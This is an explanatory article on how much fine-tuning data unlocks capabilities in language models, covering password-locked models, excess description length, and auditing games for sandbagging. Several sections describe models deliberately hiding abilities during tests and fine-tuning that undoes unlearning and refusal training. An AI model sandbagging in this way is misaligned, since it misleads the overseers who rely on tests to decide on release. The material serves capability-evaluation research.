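# How much training data it takes to unlock a capability an AI model lacks

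## What it means for a model to lack a capability

A large language model writes text one token at a time (a token is usually a short word or part of a longer one), and billions of numbers, called weights, determine which token comes next. Its developer sets the weights by training on text. When a finished model fails at a task, the developer or an outside tester can train it further on examples of the task and see whether it then succeeds. The amount of further training this takes varies by orders of magnitude. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide abilities such as writing code, and further training on a single worked example often restored most of the hidden performance. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about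 dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications). Further training on 305 million tokens of such text did not make up for what the filter had removed.

Both sets of models did badly on tests beforehand, but Greenblatt's models could already write code, while O'Brien's had never learned the biology. Developers rely on tests of dangerous capabilities when they decide whether to release a model, so it matters whether a low score reflects an ability the model has but didn't show or knowledge it never learned.

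### How training gives a model its abilities

In pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts the weights to make each actual next token more probable. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, a modest amount by commercial standards.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of data. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, is often ten to a thousand times lower than in pretraining, according to *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). The data usually consist of demonstrations, each pairing a task with a good answer, and the training makes those answers more probable. This is imitation, but it can teach the model something new. Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability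 Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that the method places no limit on where the answers come from. If a stronger model or a long search produced them, the trained model may pick up behavior it would never have arrived at alone.

Reinforcement learning does without answers to copy. The model generates its own, a person or a program scores them, and the training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In a simple version that Greenblatt and colleagues used, the model answers 640 problems, the researchers fine-tune it on the best 64 answers, and the cycle repeats. Many versions also penalize the model for drifting far from its starting point. Li and Liu show what the ideal result of such training looks like. If p₀(y) is the original probability of an answer y, R(y) its reward and β the strength of the penalty, the new probability is proportional to

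p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β).

Suppose a model gives the right answer once in 1,000 tries and a particular wrong answer in half of them, and that a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The right answer starts out 500 times less likely, but it overtakes the wrong one once β drops below roughly 0.16, because 1/β then exceeds the natural logarithm of 500, about 6.2. A rare success can therefore become the usual result quite suddenly, without the model gaining any new ability. An answer with an original probability of zero stays at zero, however large its reward. In practice, an answer too rare to turn up during training doesn't become more likely either, because it never gets scored.

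LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources to carry out either kind of training. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, a typical LoRA run might train two smaller tables of 4,096 by 8, or 65,536 numbers in all. O'Brien and colleagues ran half of their fine-tuning attacks with LoRA and half on the full set of weights.

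Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model that went through these stages. They pretrained talkie on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers and patents. It could then continue a text but wasn't suited to conversation, so they fine-tuned it on questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Next they used preference training, a relative of reinforcement learning, with a modern AI model as judge. The judge's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. A final round of training on demonstrations made its conversation smoother.

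### Exhibiting a capability and possessing one

Greenblatt and colleagues informally define what it means to exhibit and to possess a capability. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. For example, if the task is translating single words from French to English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not, because the model could then look up the answers.

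O'Brien's filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. By Greenblatt's definition, they still lacked the knowledge, but that distinction might not matter to a user with a search tool.

A test can show that a model has a capability, but showing that it lacks one would require ruling out every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of. Greenblatt and colleagues concede that this is difficult. They also note that their definition leaves out abilities that no prompt reveals but a little fine-tuning would. This is a serious omission when judging open-weight models, because anyone can download and fine-tune them.

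Other definitions classify some capabilities differently. For Jain and colleagues, a model has a capability, over some range of inputs, if a simple linear calculation on the activity of one of its layers yields the right output, even if the model's final answer is wrong. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates latent capabilities, which prompting or direct adjustment of the model's internal activity can bring out, from absent ones, which need training. An ability that returns after one training example could thus count as present under the first definition and absent under the second. When studying how much data a capability takes, "absent" is more useful if it covers only what a model never acquired. Otherwise it puts cases that take one example in the same category as cases that take 305 million tokens.

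Li and Liu ask what a language model can produce within a given budget of attempts, search and training. The budget matters because a model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string of tokens, so it could possibly produce almost any correct answer. A model that fails on one try may succeed once in a hundred, so whether it "can" do the task depends on how many tries the tester allows. This seems right, and it means that a claim that a model cannot do something is incomplete unless it states the budget.

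### Refused, hidden, suppressed and absent capabilities

A refused capability is one the model has but declines to use because of safety training. Chat models often decline to help with dangerous tasks, even when their pretraining data covered the subject well. Jain and colleagues found, in small artificial models, that fine-tuning usually leaves an existing ability in place and adds a thin "wrapper" over it. Removing a few weights could bring the old behavior back. They suspect that safety training works the same way. To find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, a developer can test a "helpful-only" version, trained to comply with all requests. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* warns that some aversion to harmful tasks might remain even in that version.

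A capability is hidden when some prompt would bring out good performance but the tester doesn't know which one. Greenblatt's models, which performed well only when the prompt contained a password, are an artificial example. Natural examples are scarce. Greenblatt and colleagues cite only one, from Ethan Perez and colleagues, who found in 2022 that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A tester using that persona would have underestimated those models. The larger worry is sandbagging, where a model conceals its true abilities during a test.

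Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning, but this usually only suppresses the capability. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with one such method, circuit breaking, which trains LoRA weights to scramble the model's internal activity on a chosen subject and leave other subjects alone. Fine-tuning on general encyclopedia articles, with no special connection to biology, quickly undid the scrambling.

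Programming is a good example of a capability that Talkie lacks. Its training text predates the digital computer, apart from some later material that slipped through the filter. When Levine and colleagues put examples of Python programs in the prompt, models of this kind solved a few test problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, the model turned an encoding function into a decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. A version fine-tuned on much more data, 100,000 records of software work, solved 4.48% of 446 programming problems, or about 20, according to the model card for *talkie-1930-coder*. Featherless' *talkie-web-coder* lists 5.75% for a version of the same design that had web text in pretraining and similar fine-tuning. Both scores are so low that the small gap between them is weak evidence of how much the web text helped.

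A tester who looks only at scores may be unable to tell these cases apart. A human reader can recognize a refusal, but an automatic grader marks it wrong. Before any fine-tuning, O'Brien's filtered and circuit-broken models scored about the same on biology, although the filtered models lacked the knowledge and the circuit-broken models had it in scrambled form. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which testers could not reliably identify the models that were hiding abilities, even with fine-tuning allowed, partly because fine-tuning sometimes also improved models that were hiding nothing. Seeing a model improve is not enough to tell the cases apart either, because accuracy can rise with more data both when training draws out an old ability and when it teaches a new one (*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*,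 2026).

A model can also score poorly because it struggles with a test's format, even if it knows the subject. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by fine-tuning a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, from which they had removed the sensitive biology. Both models gained about two percentage points on the biology test, and the gap of nearly ten points between them remained, so the filtered model's lower score is more likely due to missing knowledge than to the format. High scores can mislead too, because some questions can be answered without knowing the subject. On the original version of that test, which has four options per question, always picking the longest answer scores 46%.

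A model can partly lack a capability. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tracked models learning to match medical terms to their catalog identifiers. The best predictor of how fast a model learned a pair was latent knowledge, information already in the weights that did not reliably show in its answers. The study's tentative explanation is that fine-tuning strengthened a faint association where one existed and otherwise had to create one. The same model can therefore need very different amounts of data to learn two facts from the same catalog.

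### Counting training data

Researchers report the size of a fine-tuning run in several units that are easy to mix up. A training example is one item, such as a question with its answer or a passage of text. The number of unique examples excludes repeats. An epoch is one pass through the whole set. Training software normally processes examples in batches and adjusts the model's weights once per batch, and each adjustment is a step. The total number of examples processed, including repeats, is therefore the number of steps times the batch size, or equivalently the number of unique examples times the number of epochs.

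With a batch size of 16, one pass through 100 examples takes about six steps, while a run of 100 steps processes 1,600 examples. Those could be 1,600 different examples or the same 100 repeated sixteen times. So a developer who reports that a safeguard "survived 100 steps" may have tested it against sixteen times as many different examples as one who reports that it "survived 100 examples", or against the same number.

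Published experiments differ by more than that. O'Brien and colleagues list the largest settings in ten earlier studies of fine-tuning attacks. Łucki and colleagues went up to 3,000 steps with one example per batch, which makes 3,000 examples processed. Tamirisa and colleagues stopped at 500 steps but used batches of up to 128, for as many as 64,000. (The list gives each study's maximum steps and batch size separately, so these products are upper limits.)

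O'Brien's run trained on 160,000 sequences (10,000 steps with a batch size of 16), made up of about 80,000 unique examples, each seen twice. At no more than 2,048 tokens per sequence, that is at most 328 million tokens, consistent with the 305 million they report. In Greenblatt's experiment, the researchers trained for many epochs on a single demonstration, compared with O'Brien's roughly 80,000 unique examples. The tasks also differed, since Greenblatt's involved writing code and O'Brien's involved recalling facts.

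Even unique examples differ in how much information they carry. A worked solution to a coding problem can be hundreds of tokens long, while the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred examples to recover most of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions. They suggest that a full written answer carries more information than a letter and is harder for the model to memorize.

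## Measuring in bits what fine-tuning adds

Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues count bits of information instead of examples in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), estimates how much information a model takes in from its training examples that also helps it with new examples of the same task. They want to distinguish elicitation, which brings out a capability the weights already support, from teaching, which gives the model knowledge or skill that the weights did not contain. Two models can match each other's scores both before and after fine-tuning, yet take in very different amounts of information during it.

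### From a prediction to a number of bits

Suppose two people have copies of the same language model, and one wants to send the other the answer to a question. They can agree on a code that uses short strings of zeros and ones for answers that are probable under the model and longer strings for the rest. The best such code uses −log₂ p bits for an answer with probability p, so an answer with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/16 takes 4. The number of bits is also the model's loss on that answer, which training reduces, so a model that predicts the answer better allows a shorter message.

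Donoway and colleagues imagine that Alice has a set of questions with answers, while Bob has only the questions. They start with identical models and agree on every detail of the training. Alice encodes the first answer using the model and sends it. Bob decodes it, and both train their copies on it, so the copies stay identical. Alice then encodes the second answer with the updated model, and they repeat this for the remaining answers. Bob then has every answer and can build an exact copy of Alice's fine-tuned model, although she never sent him any weights. The length of her message is the sum of the losses on each example just before the model trained on it.

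Part of that message reflects unpredictability that training never removed. The average loss of the final model on new examples of the task, called the test loss, estimates how much. For n training examples, with ℓᵢ as the loss on example i before the model trains on it,

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × (final test loss).

If four examples have losses of 4, 2, 1 and 1 bits, Alice sends 8 bits in total. If the final test loss is 1 bit, sending four new answers would still take 4 bits, so the EDL is 8 − 4 = 4 bits. The first example contributed 3 of those bits and the second contributed 1. The last two added nothing because the model's loss on them already equaled its final test loss.

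Only the first pass through the data counts toward the sum, because Bob needs no new message to go over the same answers again. Later passes can still raise the EDL by lowering the test loss. If they lowered it to 0.5 bits in this example, the EDL would be 8 − 2 = 6 bits. Later passes can also make the model worse on new examples as it memorizes the old ones, and the EDL can then become negative. Donoway and colleagues prove that the EDL is never negative on average, as long as no training step raises the expected loss on new examples.

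Other researchers have arrived at similar quantities. Surplus description length, which Whitney and colleagues proposed in 2021, subtracts the lowest loss the model could reach. That loss is usually unknown, so EDL subtracts the loss the model did reach. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and its quick estimate is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), nearly the same area gives the number of bits needed to describe the trained model, so a simple model is one that takes few examples to learn. The arithmetic behind EDL is therefore fairly standard, but using it to tell elicitation from teaching is newer and less certain.

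### Random answers, single rules and long lists of facts

Donoway and colleagues use several artificial cases to show how the measure behaves. In one, the answers are random. If there are four equally likely options, encoding each training answer takes 2 bits before the model has trained on it, and encoding each new answer still takes 2 bits after training. The EDL is zero, even if the model has memorized every training answer.

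Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured memorization, which EDL leaves out. They trained LoRA adapters (the small sets of added weights) to memorize random 64-token sequences, each carrying 704 bits. An adapter with 197,000 weights stored more than 600,000 bits. Sequences outside the training set became essentially no easier to predict, so the EDL of this training would be about zero. EDL measures how much of what a model learned carries over to new examples, which can be far less than the total it stored.

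In another case, the model only has to find out which of several rules applies. The answer to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example may settle which kind of answer the task calls for. Suppose there are eight equally likely rules and each gives a different answer to the first question. Encoding the correct answer takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and seeing it rules out the other seven rules. If the model can already apply the remaining rule, it gets every later question right. The EDL stays at 3 bits whether there are ten questions or ten million, so a single example can bring out a broad ability.

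An example can't add more bits to EDL than there are in its label, which is the answer the model is trained to give. Donoway and colleagues put the limit at the smaller of log₂ k and log₂ m, where k is the number of equally likely labels and m is the number of possible rules. If a model was guessing evenly among four options, the letter of the correct answer carries at most 2 bits, which helps explain why Greenblatt's multiple-choice tasks took so many examples.

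They also write that a yes-or-no label can carry log₂ m bits about which rule applies, even when that is much more than one. This can be true of a surprising label, but not on average, because the average information a label gives about the rule cannot exceed the label's entropy, which is at most 1 bit here. For example, if seven of eight equally likely rules predict "no" and one predicts "yes", a "yes" gives 3 bits and identifies the rule. But "yes" comes up only one time in eight, so the average over both answers is about 0.54 bits. Identifying one of eight equally likely rules from yes-or-no labels therefore takes at least three examples on average. That is still very few, so the correction doesn't undermine the argument that elicitation needs little data.

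Learning many separate facts is much more expensive. Suppose a task consists of K unrelated facts, each training example covers one of them at random, and knowing a fact saves Δ bits whenever it comes up. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after a shopper who wants a full set of coupons and keeps getting duplicates. Seeing every fact at least once takes K × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K) examples on average. For 1,000 facts that is about 7,485, and the last missing fact alone takes 1,000 of them. The expected EDL after n examples is approximately

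K × Δ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)].

With 1,000 facts worth 10 bits each, the formula gives these values:

| Examples | Different facts seen | Total EDL (bits) | EDL per example (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 47 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 2,642 | 2.64 |
| 1,790 | 833 | 5,342 | 2.98 |
| 7,485 | 999 | 9,952 | 1.33 |

The EDL per example rises at first because each new fact makes more of the test predictable, then falls because most examples repeat known facts. Donoway and colleagues describe the peak as close to full coverage, but by their formula, it occurs at about 1.79 examples per fact, when one fact in six is still missing.

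Now suppose a different model already knows all 1,000 facts and needs one example to find out that the task calls for them. If that example adds 10 bits to the EDL and the rest add none, the total stays at 10 bits after the first example. The EDL per example is 10 bits for one example, 0.1 for a hundred and 0.01 for a thousand. It only falls, while the other model's rises before it falls. By the end, the other model's total is about a thousand times larger. Donoway and colleagues formally distinguish elicitation, which has a small total EDL and a falling EDL per example, from teaching, which has a large total and an EDL per example that may rise first.

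The table also shows how EDL can understate what a model has learned. After 100 examples the model has learned 95 facts totalling 950 bits, but the EDL is only 47 bits, because most new questions would be about other facts. EDL can also understate learning about rare kinds of question. A rule that reduces the loss by 5 bits on 1% of questions lowers the average loss by only 0.05 bits. If those are the dangerous questions, a low EDL over the whole test would not show that the model is safe.

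Learning the format of the answers can make teaching look like elicitation. Suppose a model's answers must follow a template, and that not knowing it initially adds 8 bits of loss per answer, falling steadily to zero over the first 10 examples. Lacking the skill adds another 3 bits per answer, which fall steadily to zero over 10,000 examples. The EDL per example is then about 4 bits at 10 examples, 0.4 at 100 and 0.2 at 1,000, before it climbs to 1.5 at 10,000. A tester who stopped at 500 examples would see a steadily falling curve and might conclude that the model already had the skill, when it had learned little more than the template. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the loss on the part of the answer that depends on the skill. Teaching the format beforehand also helps.

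### Elicitation and teaching in real models

Donoway also ran the experiments for a companion study, *Bits That Count* (2026), which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The experiments covered arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The models included Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B, named after a collection of simple children's stories.

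Eliciting an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one, for comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits in a single example unlocked a large part of the best performance a model could reach. As the dataset grew, EDL per token fell steadily with elicitation but rose at first with teaching, as predicted.

Two control experiments make these results more convincing. Randomly shuffling the labels reduced EDL to nearly zero, so EDL was not just measuring the effort of training. In the other experiment, the model learned a relevant skill, such as multiplication through its operator notation, before the main task. This turned a teaching task into an elicitation task and reduced the information it required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The second control matters more because it changes what the model knows beforehand while keeping the task the same.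 It can therefore show that prior knowledge causes the difference, which a comparison of easy and hard tasks could not.

A low EDL does not prove that the model already had the ability. Suppose a developer teaches a model a new four-digit code. If all 10,000 possibilities were equally likely, the code contains about 13.3 bits of information, and one example may be enough to learn it. The total EDL is small and the EDL per example falls from then on, exactly as in elicitation, although the model could not have known the code. EDL measures how much new information a task took, and a small amount can be either a pointer to an old ability or a short new fact. Low EDL is much stronger evidence of an existing ability when the skill is complicated. A model that starts writing working programs after taking up 50 bits must already have had most of what it needed, because 50 bits is far too little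 to specify how to program.

*Bits That Count* also uses EDL, divided by the number of trained parameters (here, the adapter's weights), to predict when LoRA will do worse than training all the weights. LoRA starts to do worse at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter in elicitation, and above about 1 bit per parameter in teaching. For an adapter with 65,536 parameters, that would be roughly 655 to 6,550 bits in elicitation and more than 65,000 in teaching.

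In teaching, a plausible explanation is that the adapter has run out of room. Tan and colleagues found that LoRA adapters on a small model could store 2.0 to 3.4 bits of random data per parameter, compared with 3.95 when the whole model was trained. The figure depended on the adapter's size, its position in the network and the length of training. On a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, adapters in the layers that process each token separately stored 2.27 bits per parameter, while adapters of similar size in the attention layers, which combine information across tokens, stored 0.53. A limit of around 1 bit per parameter is therefore unsurprising.

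The much lower limit in elicitation is harder to explain, because it is at most a twentieth of what most of Tan's adapters could hold. Some of the gap might arise because fine-tuning on demonstrations also stores incidental details of the examples, which take up room but do not count toward EDL. Donoway and colleagues call the basis of both thresholds an open question.

Pretraining doesn't seem to increase how much information an adapter can store. Tan and colleagues attached an adapter to a network with random weights and let training adjust the scale of the network's output. The adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than the 2.96 stored on a pretrained network. The benefit of pretraining in elicitation must therefore come from what the frozen weights contain.

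### How few parameters can carry the change

Counting trained parameters is another way to check how little information elicitation needs. A parameter stored in 16 bits can hold at most 16 bits of information, so training 100 of them can add at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, to a model. If training so few parameters greatly improves the model's performance, most of the ability must come from the weights that stayed fixed.

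In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) let a model's weights move only along a limited number of random directions. Training adjusts one number per direction, and each number shifts many weights at once in a fixed pattern. The researchers looked for the smallest number of directions that reaches 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning. For BERT-base, a language model with 110 million weights, that number was 1,861 on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, according to *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023).

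A model can reach 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning with less than 90% of the improvement over guessing. If ordinary fine-tuning gets 85% of answers right, 90% of that score is 76.5%. On a task with two equally common answers, guessing gets 50%, so a model that scores 76.5% has made only about three quarters of the improvement.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter measure, the share of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one that is recovered. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of this gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. For a model that scored 40% before full fine-tuning and 80% after, that would mean scores of up to 60% and 78%. The share recovered follows a logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grows, rising in an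 S shape and leveling off near a ceiling. The pattern held across tasks, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

These numbers are upper limits on what elicitation needs, since a better choice of parameters might do the same with fewer. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) presents a better choice, TinyLoRA, which trains a few numbers that recombine the main patterns already in the model's weights. The researchers applied it to a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion weights, using reinforcement learning on grade-school math problems. Training 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%.

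Training so few parameters still used a lot of data. Morris and colleagues went through 7,500 problems three times and sampled four answers to each problem on each pass, for a total of 90,000 scored answers. The parameter count limits how much information the finished change contains, but finding the right values can take far more data than those values could hold.

The size of the gain also depends on the starting score. For a second set of runs, which trained on harder problems, Morris and colleagues took the untrained model's score from an earlier study, which reported 88.2% on the same grade-school test. Training 13 parameters raised it only to 91.8%. Some of the jump from 76% may therefore reflect a change in how the model presents its answers. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for example toward longer solutions.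 The gain did extend beyond easy problems. Averaged over six math tests, training 13 parameters raised the score from 40.3% to 50.1%, which is about two thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion.

Qwen models needed roughly a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. This might be because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems, as other researchers have suggested. If so, the 13-parameter result is a good example of elicitation but a poor guide to how many parameters must be trained for tasks unlike those in the pretraining data. The number needed also depends on the task. In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026), nearly identical image models needed more trainable dimensions to sort pictures into 100 categories than into 10.

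The training method also makes a large difference. When Morris and colleagues trained the same model on demonstrations instead, it reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Training on demonstrations required updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They think this is because imitation trains the model to reproduce everything in a demonstration, including wording irrelevant to solving the problem. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most 1 bit of information per sampled answer, but that information is relevant to the task.

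Tan and colleagues' measurements support this explanation. They trained the same adapter on three-digit addition, once with demonstrations and once with reinforcement learning. At equal accuracy, the adapter stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples when it learned from demonstrations. They also planted secret two-digit numbers in the training data for another task. The adapter stored 92% of the information in these numbers when trained on demonstrations and none when trained with reinforcement learning, because the model rarely or never generated the numbers itself. Reinforcement learning can therefore bring out an ability with a very small change to the weights, but it is a poor way to teach facts that the model wouldn't produce on its own.

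### How far EDL can settle a particular case

EDL depends on the training procedure as well as the model and data. In the earlier example, losses of 4, 2, 1 and 1 bits and a final test loss of 1 gave an EDL of 4 bits. With a lower learning rate, the losses might be 4, 3.5, 3 and 2.5. If further passes still brought the test loss down to 1, the EDL would be 13 − 4 = 9 bits. If the developer processed all four examples in one batch, every loss would be measured before any training, and the losses might all be 4. With the same final test loss, the EDL would be 16 − 4 = 12 bits.

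Donoway and colleagues consider this desirable, because some procedures do extract information more efficiently than others, and they advise holding the procedure fixed when comparing models. That works for comparisons, but a single EDL value is weak evidence about whether a model already had an ability, since an inefficient procedure can make elicitation appear to require many bits. Differences of several orders of magnitude, like those in *Bits That Count*, are harder to attribute to the procedure. The theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it does not apply directly to reinforcement learning results like those of Morris and colleagues.

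The choice of examples adds noise, especially in small datasets. The uncertainty in EDL per example shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n examples, so a hundred times as many examples make it about ten times smaller. A striking result from a single example is weak evidence about the model until it is replicated with other examples.

A tester can calculate EDL only after training, because the formula includes the final test loss. By then, the tester already knows how well the model did and how many examples it took. EDL adds a common unit for tasks with long and short answers, and a curve whose shape may show whether the model was learning something new. But each point on that curve requires a complete training run on a dataset of a different size. According to Donoway and colleagues, it is still unknown whether the early part of a curve can predict how good a model will eventually become.

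The tester also needs good examples of the task, plus others held back to measure the test loss. These may be hard to get for a dangerous capability, and if the model lacks the capability, measuring the total number of bits needed to teach it means actually teaching it. The tester can't avoid this by stopping early, because an EDL near zero could mean that the model already did the task well, that the examples contained nothing it could generalize from, or that the training failed. A low test loss would point to the first explanation, but a high one wouldn't distinguish between the other two.

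## Recovering a hidden capability from demonstrations

Restoring a hidden ability should take little data if the training that hid it left it mostly intact. Jain and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning leaves abilities intact, using small artificial models so they could control what each model had learned.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Jain and colleagues pretrained one of their models to count how often a chosen letter appears in a string. In one version, the chosen letter was "a" in 99.9% of the counting examples and "b" in the rest. They then fine-tuned the model to count "b" on strings that always had exactly one more "b" than "a", so it could get the right answer either by learning to count "b" properly or by continuing to count "a" and adding one.

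It seems to have done the latter, because it gave correct answers only for strings with the one-letter difference. A simple linear calculation on its internal activity could still recover the number of "a"s, although the model no longer output it. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, switching off the "wrapper", which consisted of 5 to 15 neurons (individual computing units in the network), restored the ability to count "a"s and damaged the new ability.

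Jain and colleagues also reversed the fine-tuning by training models to count "a" again. Models that had practiced more with "b" in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, while the version with almost no practice on "b" took about 3,000. A comparison model, which had learned to count "b" but not "a", took 4,500 steps and needed a higher learning rate. The old ability therefore greatly reduced the training needed in some versions, but only by about a third in the version that relied on the shortcut.

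The researchers then pretrained models to write simple children's stories with features such as a plot twist on request, and fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. One model still put a twist in 12% of its stories. After 30 steps of training to write twists again, the share was 56%, and after 300 steps it was 69%. A model that had seen no twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but reached only 31% and 44% at the same points. By 3,000 steps it had caught up. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of 1/16, so each may come from only 16 stories, and the exact values deserve little weight. The models' loss on these stories is better evidence, because it fell within 30 to 300 steps in models that had once written twists and never got as low in the comparison models.

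A wrapper isn't inevitable. In some of the counting experiments, a higher learning rate changed the underlying computation as well.

### Locking a model with a password

Jain's models switched from one task to another. A model that hides its abilities during a test would instead do the same task well or badly depending on the situation, and Greenblatt and colleagues built their password-locked models to behave this way. They fine-tuned each model on answers from a strong model when the password appeared before and after the problem, and on answers from a much weaker model when the password was missing or wrong. The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Four fifths of the examples with weak answers contained a wrong password, which taught the model to respond to that exact sentence and not to any odd text.

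With this design, the researchers can check that the ability is still there by entering the password and measuring it. They then use the score with the password as a ceiling when judging any attempt to unlock the model without it.

For three of the four main tasks, the weak answers came from Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights, compared with about 7 billion for the locked models. Greenblatt and colleagues first fine-tuned Pythia-1B to imitate the strong model, because otherwise its answers often weren't real attempts at the problem.

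| Task | Problems | Locked model | Demonstrations for unlocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | GPT-4's solutions |
| Mathematics (the MATH dataset) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining what is wrong with faulty code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Reference explanations |
| Multiple-choice questions (the MMLU benchmark) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Correct letters |

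The researchers used 40% of the problems for locking, 30% for unlocking, 20% for testing and 10% for training the weak model. These sets didn't overlap, so a locked model couldn't improve its test score by memorizing the answers in the demonstrations.

### One demonstration or several hundred

On the three tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Restoring performance on the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations.

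Greenblatt and colleagues give two reasons, that a letter contains little information and that it is easy to memorize. The second is probably more important. At up to 2 bits each, ten letters could in principle pick out one rule from about a million, so a few dozen questions should be plenty if information were the only constraint. But a model can fit ten letters by memorizing them, without changing how it answers any other question. Some of the letters will also match what the locked model would have answered anyway, which leaves little for training to correct.

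Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organization FAR.AI and the AI developer Anthropic, found similar results in a model ten times larger. They made two locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, called Cedar and Oak. Cedar underperformed on many tests, while Oak underperformed only on Intercode CTF, a set of cybersecurity challenges. Training on one successful solution by a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus recovered all the hidden performance on the test the solution came from. The testers picked the training epoch with the largest gain on the test itself, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

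Some of the gains were larger than what the lock had hidden. Oak gained about 35 percentage points on Intercode CTF, although the password raised its score by only 13. The demonstration must have done more than undo the lock, perhaps by showing the model a better way to use the tools. In tic-tac-toe, even models with no hidden ability often went to nearly 100% after one demonstration. The computer opponent always made the same moves in reply, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves it had seen. The demonstration supplied the answer, much as one example can teach a model a new four-digit code. A large gain from a single demonstration is therefore better evidence of a hidden ability when the test problems can't all have the same solution.

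### Training on one subject to unlock another

A tester may have demonstrations for only some of the tasks that matter. To see how much these help on the other tasks, Greenblatt and colleagues unlocked models with examples from a single domain and tested them on the remaining domains. They divided the mathematics problems by topic and by difficulty, and the multiple-choice questions by subject. They also locked one model on both coding and mathematics.

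Training on one part of the mathematics dataset was as effective at restoring performance on the rest as training on a mixture. Coding demonstrations also helped with mathematics, and vice versa. On the multiple-choice questions, the benefit usually carried over but varied by subject.

More surprisingly, demonstrations from one domain also unlocked the others in models with a different password for each domain. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained these models to answer badly if the prompt contained the password for the wrong domain. They suggest that answering correctly in general remains more salient to the model than answering correctly only in one domain, such as biology. However, these models were less thoroughly locked to begin with, especially where the domains were hard to tell apart, as with levels of difficulty. They did better without the password and worse with it than models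 with a single password. It is therefore unclear how well the result would hold for a model with properly separate locks.

Greenblatt and colleagues also left one domain out of the locking, then trained on demonstrations from it to see whether that would unlock the model more easily. They describe this as not very effective. The model had also come to perform poorly in that domain without being trained to, and unlocking it took about as many examples as before.

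Taylor's two models show when this kind of transfer fails. For Cedar, a demonstration from almost any test improved the results on others (tic-tac-toe was the exception). For Oak, demonstrations from other tests did almost nothing for Intercode CTF, because Oak wasn't deliberately underperforming on those tests and the training had nothing to correct. If a model underperforms only on dangerous tasks, harmless demonstrations may not recover the hidden capability, and the tester needs good examples of the dangerous task itself.

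Taylor and colleagues also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, but this didn't help either. Refusals fell almost to zero, but test scores mostly fell too. Hofstätter and colleagues had reported success with this kind of training in 2025. Taylor and colleagues think the results may differ because earlier researchers often used training data much closer to the tests.

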